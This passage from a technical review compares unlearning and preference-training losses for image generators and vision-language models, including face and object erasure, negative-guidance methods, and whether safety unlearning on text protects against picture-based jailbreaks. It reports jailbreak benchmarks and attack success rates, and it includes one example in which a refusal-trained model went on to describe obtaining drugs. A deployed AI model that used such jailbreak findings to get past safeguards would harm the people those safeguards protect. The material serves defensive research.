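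Using close pairs to remove one celebrity's face can also make other celebrities harder to recognise. Before training, a detector recognised celebrities other than Angelina Jolie in 68% of the pictures DreamShaper made of them. After Patel and colleagues removed Jolie, it recognised the others in 9% of pictures with Diffusion-DPO, 26% with DUO and 55% with CePU. With three versions of ESD, which doesn't use pairs, the rate was between 0.4% and 20%. A pair protects what its two pictures have in common, such as the pose and the background, but it doesn't directly protect other faces, which may depend on many of the same features as the removed face.

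Patel and colleagues also tried an NPO-style loss, because an object such as a church has no obvious good counterpart. They dropped the good picture from the comparison and kept the retain loss:

L = −log σ(β × e(bad)) + λ × (retain loss)

Here e is the consistency error relative to the reference model. Across ten kinds of object, the model completely stopped producing the target, and a classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. That accuracy was 59.3% with FADE and 36.8% with ESD. A loss without good counterparts can therefore remove an object precisely, at least when combined with a retain loss. The experiments didn't include a version without one.

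### Guidance away from a bad model

Image generators already use a contrast when they make a picture. At each step, classifier-free guidance computes one prediction with the prompt, c, and one without it, u, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + w × (c − u)

With w at 1, the result is c. A typical value is 7.5, which moves the prediction far past c, away from u. The ESD-style target given earlier is the same formula with w at −1. A developer can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, such as "blurry", to move away from something specific.

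Preference training can leave some of this contrast unused. Suppose training improves a prediction by shifting it by s. If c and u both shift by s, their difference stays the same and the guided prediction shifts only by s. If c shifts by s and u by −s, the guided prediction shifts by (2w − 1) × s, or 14s when w is 7.5, so making u worse can improve the final picture.

*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a second model on the same preference pairs with the labels reversed. The second model learns to make pictures that people dislike, and guidance uses its predictions as u. The paper calls this negative preference optimization, but it isn't the NPO loss used for language models, which makes bad outputs less likely. Diffusion-NPO makes them more likely in the second model, which is used only to steer the generator away from them.

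The two models can't differ too much. If their predictions were unrelated random noise, guidance with w at 7.5 would multiply the variance by about 98. Wang, Shui and colleagues therefore mix some of the good model's weights into the bad one, which also makes the bad model less bad. In *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that the bad model favoured the disliked picture in 63.8% of pairs before mixing and only 52.3% after. *Self-NPO* (2025), a later variant of Wang, Shui and colleagues' method, obtains the bad model without any preference data.

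CHATS also uses two models, but fits each one to its own pictures:

L = −log σ(r₁(good) + r₂(bad))

Here r₁ and r₂ measure how much better the first and second models fit a picture than the reference does. Fu and colleagues add the two scores because subtracting the second, as DPO does, would make the second model collapse. The loss therefore never trains either model away from anything, and repulsion happens only during guidance.

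The ablation suggests that the second model accounts for only a small part of the gain. On an in-house generator, ordinary training on the good pictures alone raised the automatic judge's score for photographs from 26.09 to 28.70. Using two models and a modified form of guidance raised it to 29.30. Ordinary training on the good and bad pictures together reached 28.64, so the quality of the dataset probably mattered more than the labels.

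Tee and colleagues train a single model, Diff-SNPO, using the normal labels when it sees the prompt and the reversed labels when it doesn't. Their first attempt produced increasingly blurry pictures as the good pictures became less likely. They fixed this by replacing R(bad) in the DPO loss with

0.9 × R(bad) + 0.1

where R is the ratio to the reference model, as before. This quantity can't fall below 0.1, so there is little to gain from suppressing a picture that is already unlikely. Once R(bad) reaches 0.01, the replacement has cut the push against the bad picture to about 8% of what DPO would apply with the same overall weight.

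The table shows their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. PickScore and ImageReward are automatic judges that imitate human preferences.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.64 | 0.12 | 22.13 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.01 | 0.30 | 22.59 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 21.46 | 0.38 | 22.67 | 0.98 |
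| CHATS | 21.05 | 0.30 | 22.34 | 1.05 |
| Diff-SNPO | 22.24 | 0.69 | 22.69 | 1.01 |

On the older model, Diff-SNPO was clearly best. On SDXL, the three methods with a negative branch were hardly better than Diffusion-DPO, and several of the differences fall within the margins of error. All these tests measure whether people would like the pictures, so they don't show whether a negative branch prevents harmful ones. A user with the weights can also leave out the negative branch, as with a steering vector.

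### Parallels with language models

Image generators clearly show collapse without an anchor, and they also show likelihood displacement. The evidence for close pairs is weaker. The argument for them is plausible and DUO's sample pictures support it, but no experiment here compares close pairs with loose ones while keeping everything else the same. Patel and colleagues came nearest when they varied how much noise they added before turning an unsafe picture into a safe one. The amount of noise made little difference to nudity removal or side effects, so pairs may not need to match very precisely.

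The squeezing effect has no exact counterpart in diffusion models, because they predict continuous values and have no softmax that forces the probability of some outputs to rise when that of others falls. These experiments also do not show what an NPO-style loss does to a generator when used alone, or how the internal changes it causes compare with those from Diffusion-DPO.

Protection against new kinds of harm is also largely untested. The nudity experiments used new attack prompts but tested the same harm as in training. Park and colleagues found violence too varied to remove all at once, so they trained separate sets of added weights against blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged them. This suggests that suppressing one kind of violent picture may not do much to suppress the others.

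## Does training on text protect a model that also reads images?

Most vision-language models consist of a language model with an image reader attached. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a projection layer converts these into lists of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the user's words together and writes its answer:

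image tokens = projection(encoder(picture))

answer = language model(text tokens, image tokens)

Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful pictures, so developers would like to train on text alone. A harmful answer is text whether the request came in words or in a picture, so a loss that makes the answer itself unlikely should protect against both. But if training teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests by their wording, the model may miss the same request in a picture, because image tokens needn't resemble the tokens of any word.

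### Training on text, testing on pictures

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested text-only training on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, two open models with 7-billion-parameter language models. They trained a small set of weights added to the language model and left the vision encoder and projection layer unchanged. Their full loss was

L = 0.5 × log p(harmful answer) − log p(refusal) + KL penalty on harmless inputs

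The first term is gradient ascent. They call the method unlearning, but the refusal term means that its objective isn't negative-only.

For text-only unlearning, the harmful answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset. The same loss was also applied to FigStep, a narrow set of pictures that all show a harmful request as typed text. For comparison, positive-only training used refusals for harmful requests and the original model's answers for harmless ones. This training was run on FigStep and again on JailbreakV, a more varied set that combines attacks from eight sources.

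The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs a subtly altered picture with harmless-looking text, and miniJailBreakV contains JailbreakV examples held out from training.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, miniJailBreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
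| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Text-only unlearning | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Refusal training on FigStep | 61.1 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| Refusal training on JailbreakV | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Text-only unlearning gave the best protection in every column. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed, and training took about 2 hours, compared with about 14 for the methods that used images.

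On FigStep, the unlearning loss worked much better than refusal training. But the last row weakens the claim that the loss alone made the difference. Refusal training on varied pictures reduced attacks on LLaVA-1.5 to 7.9%, about the same as text-only unlearning, even though its training data included no harmful answers. Changing the data improved refusal training by 53 points, while changing the loss on FigStep improved results by 33 points. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures.

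It isn't clear how much of the text-only result came from gradient ascent and how much from the variety of the text. Refusal training on the harmful text and unlearning on JailbreakV would have helped to separate the two, but the paper includes neither experiment.

Gradient ascent may still help after a harmful answer has begun, when refusal training has little effect on language models. In one example, the unlearned LLaVA began "To manufacture the objects in the image" and then refused mid-sentence. The model with refusal training went on to describe how to obtain the drugs in the picture.

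### Training on pictures, testing on text

*One Modality to Forget Them All* used the same loss and weights but tested transfer in both directions. Its three models all use language models from the LLaMA family but connect pictures to them differently. LLaVA-1.5 converts the image encoder's output with a small two-layer network. InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 tokens. IDEFICS adds layers throughout the language model to bring in information from the picture.

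After the models were trained on 1,500 harmful text examples, fewer than 5% of attacks with FigStep pictures succeeded against any of them, which agrees with the earlier result. But the protection was much weaker against a more varied set of pictures of typed requests, which included role play, disguised wording and several languages. The models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of these pictures, and Llama Guard judged 16% to 39% of the replies unsafe. The paper concludes that most of the unlearned behaviour had returned. This is probably too strong, because a reply that doesn't refuse can also be nonsense, and there is no baseline for these pictures from before training.

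To test the opposite direction, the researchers trained on 1,500 picture attacks from JailbreakV. They then wrote 72 text requests about 12 subjects that appeared in the training pictures, such as explosives and drug synthesis. After this training, picture attacks almost always failed, but the text requests often still worked. The table shows the percentage of text requests that were not refused and the percentage that got a reply Llama Guard judged unsafe. CrossInf is the paper's proposed remedy.

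| Model | No refusal, before training | After | With CrossInf | Unsafe, before training | After | With CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| IDEFICS | 100 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 9.7 | 0 |

The paper attributes the differences between models to how they connect pictures and text. InstructBLIP passes every picture through the same 32 tokens, which may force the language model to handle pictures and words similarly. LLaVA's simpler connection may let the language model learn separate ways of handling them. This explanation is plausible, but the models also use different vision encoders, and one example of each design isn't enough to rule out other causes.

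The researchers also tried training only the vision encoder or only its connection to the language model. Neither gave any protection against text requests, which is unsurprising because a request without a picture doesn't use those parts.

The evidence that text training transfers better than picture training is less certain. The two directions used different training data and tests, and text training looked much weaker when the typed pictures were more varied. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from one direction having an easier test.

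CrossInf trains only the parts of the language model that seem to matter for both pictures and text. It divides the added weights into blocks, each belonging to one module in one layer, and gives each block the score

score = sum of |a · C⁻¹ · b| over all pairs of examples

Here b summarises the block's gradient on an example from the forget set, and a does the same for an example of the other kind, such as a text request when the forget set contains pictures. C adjusts for the typical size of the gradients on the forget set. The researchers then apply the usual loss to the top 30% or 50% of blocks. They use some examples of the other kind to compute the scores, but never for training. The summaries measure the gradients' size but not their direction, so a high score doesn't guarantee that training on pictures will help with text.

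Llama Guard classified almost no replies as unsafe after CrossInf, but LLaVA and InstructBLIP refused slightly less often than they did after ordinary unlearning. The paper explains that LLaVA often produces harmless nonsense, which a search for refusal phrases counts as a successful attack. When three people checked a sample of replies, they found that Llama Guard had missed about half of the unsafe ones, and about three quarters of those from models that had undergone unlearning. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than Llama Guard measured.

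For the varied typed pictures, the paper highlights the share of blocks that worked best for each model. With the shares chosen for the other tests, the rate of replies without a refusal fell from 64% to 22% on IDEFICS but rose from 58% to 64% on InstructBLIP.

### Forgetting facts about people and places

Unlearning facts produced the opposite asymmetry. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget facts about 250 real people, landmarks and other subjects that the model recognised by both name and picture. Each fact had a text version, which named the subject, and a picture version, which referred to "the person in the picture". The test pictures were different from the training pictures. Because the same facts appeared in both versions, this experiment is a better test of asymmetry than the one on harmful requests.

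They compared four objectives. Gradient ascent and NPO made true passages less likely, and their objectives were purely negative because the training data contained no facts to keep. DPO trained the model to prefer passages with false facts to the true ones, and positive-only training taught it to say "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly after training that updated all their weights. The first four result columns cover facts to forget, where lower is better. The last column covers facts to keep, measured with text questions after training on text.

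| Objective | Text training, text questions | Text training, picture questions | Picture training, picture questions | Picture training, text questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Positive-only training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 70.1 |

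Training on text with NPO lowered accuracy by 35 points on text questions but by only 12 on picture questions. Training on pictures transferred better, lowering accuracy by 37 points on picture questions and 22 on text questions. All four objectives showed this asymmetry, so whether the loss was negative-only or paired made little difference. The asymmetry also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. In one example, after text training with NPO, the model no longer gave Taylor Swift's birthplace when asked about her by name, but it answered correctly when shown her picture.

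The results may differ from those of the safety experiments because the training suppresses something different. Suppression can spread among harmful answers because they share content, but training on text to suppress a fact about one person may only weaken the link between the person's name and the fact, and leave the model able to recall the fact when it sees the person's face. Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

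NPO removed the most of the facts to forget and DPO preserved the most of the facts to keep, but these results are partly different points on the same trade-off. When NPO trained only a small set of added weights, text accuracy was 62.0% on the facts to forget and 73.8% on the facts to keep, a balance similar to DPO's in the table. Gradient ascent was clearly worse than NPO because it removed less of what the model should forget and more of what it should keep. But the model didn't collapse, even without a retain loss. When gradient ascent trained only the added weights, the largest drop on ten general benchmarks was about six points, on a test of science questions.

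Positive-only training did well on this test, although it often fails against jailbreaks. The test uses direct questions and counts any wrong answer or "I don't know" as forgetting, so it doesn't show whether the information is still in the model.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, compared gradient ascent with NPO. They trained two models on 500 profiles of invented people, each with a generated face, and then tried to remove 5% of the profiles from the models. GPT-4o scored the factual accuracy of the models' answers from 1 to 10.

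| Objective | LLaVA-1.5, people to forget | LLaVA-1.5, people to keep | Idefics2, people to forget | Idefics2, people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78 | 6.41 | 6.22 | 6.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.38 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.81 |
| NPO | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.87 | 4.57 |

NPO made LLaVA forget as much as gradient ascent did, with less damage to its answers about the people it was supposed to remember. On Idefics2, NPO also did less damage to those answers than gradient ascent, but it made the model forget much less. Neither method was precise. Gradient ascent damaged LLaVA's answers about both groups equally, and NPO damaged Idefics2's answers about the people to remember more than its answers about the people to forget.

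For this version of NPO, Liu, Dou and colleagues also used an unusual reference model, trained only on the profiles to keep. NPO's weight W therefore starts above 1 and reaches 1 only when the model gives an answer no more probability than a model that never saw the profile would. This is a sensible point to start slowing the training, but a developer who had such a reference model could use it instead.

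Another experiment, using LLaVA, compared gradient ascent on text alone with gradient ascent on pictures and text. Including pictures worked better for multiple-choice questions about pictures. Text-only training removed more of the targeted information when the model wrote an answer or filled in a blank, even when the question included a picture. It also did more damage to written answers about people the model was supposed to remember, so part of the apparent forgetting may have been a general loss of ability.

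Even after training to forget with pictures and text together, a model can still reveal the knowledge when asked a text question. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found this for both gradient ascent and NPO on the same benchmark. Its remedy scores each neuron by its importance to the forget set relative to the retain set, using inputs with and without pictures, and sets the weights of the top-scoring neurons to zero. This made forgetting more even across the two kinds of question.

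How a model first learned a fact also matters. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), some models learned facts from pictures and others from written descriptions. For models that learned from pictures, unlearning with descriptions lowered accuracy on descriptions but barely changed accuracy on pictures. So a developer who doesn't know whether a model learned something from pictures or text has good reason to train and test with both. *CLEAR* (2024), another benchmark of invented people, also found unlearning across pictures and text harder than the safety results of Chakraborty and colleagues had suggested.

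### Bad answers that are too easy

Adding pictures to the training data brings back the problem of choosing negative examples. A model might mistakenly caption a picture of a running kitten as a flying one. A caption about an unrelated scene is an easy negative, because the model already gives it a very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* argues that easy negatives make DPO unstable through the squeezing effect.

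DPO's own weight doesn't prevent this at the start of training, when it is the same for an absurd caption as for a plausible one. The paper's method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), gives the bad answer an additional weight w:

L = −log σ(β × (log R(good) − w × log R(bad)))

w = σ((average log p per token of the bad answer − floor) / τ)

R is again the ratio to the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The floor determines which answers count as easy, and τ determines how sharply the weight changes. Suppose the floor is log 0.05 and τ is 1. A bad caption with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a typical token probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.02. In both cases, training still pushes the model toward the good caption.

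Before this stage, the model goes through ordinary training on good captions with a mild extra term:

L = −log p(good) + λ × max(0, C + log p(bad))

As written, the extra term in the formula is a negative one. It lowers the probability of a bad caption when that probability is above a limit set by C, and has no effect below the limit. The paper instead describes the term as keeping bad captions from becoming too unlikely.

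The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In the second stage, GPT-4o made the bad captions by changing small details in the good ones. The table shows how closely the model's captions matched those written by people (higher scores are better) and how accurately it answered questions about pictures on two broad tests.

| Training | COCO captions | MMMU | MMBench |
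|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Positive-only training | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| CW-DPO with a constant w | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| CW-DPO without removing very easy negatives | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

CW-DPO clearly improved on ordinary DPO, but the last three rows don't support the paper's claim that the weight w was the main reason. Keeping w constant lowered the caption score by only 1.1 points, while leaving out the first stage lowered it by 5.0. Training on very easy negatives lowered it by 5.2, which is better evidence that they do harm. This result also suggests that developers should remove such examples instead of relying on w to make them harmless.

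A separate experiment used 10,000 simple examples to compare how DPO and CW-DPO changed the model's predictions. With DPO, the model often gave more than 80% of the probability to the most likely token, compared with 50% to 60% with CW-DPO. The DPO model's confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

*ACPO* suppresses the bad answer less strongly for a different reason. Good and bad descriptions of a picture often share correct words, such as the names of objects in it. Suppressing the bad description can make those words less likely too, and the model may then rely more on what usually appears in text than on the picture. ACPO reduces the suppression once the good answer is far enough ahead of the bad one, and longer answers need a larger gap.

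On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, InternVL3-14B scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. The paper attributes DPO's lower score to likelihood displacement. But in its measurements, the good answers were still more likely after DPO than under the reference model, so displacement may be only part of the reason for the extra errors. The 320,000 training pairs are private, so other researchers can't check whether they contributed.
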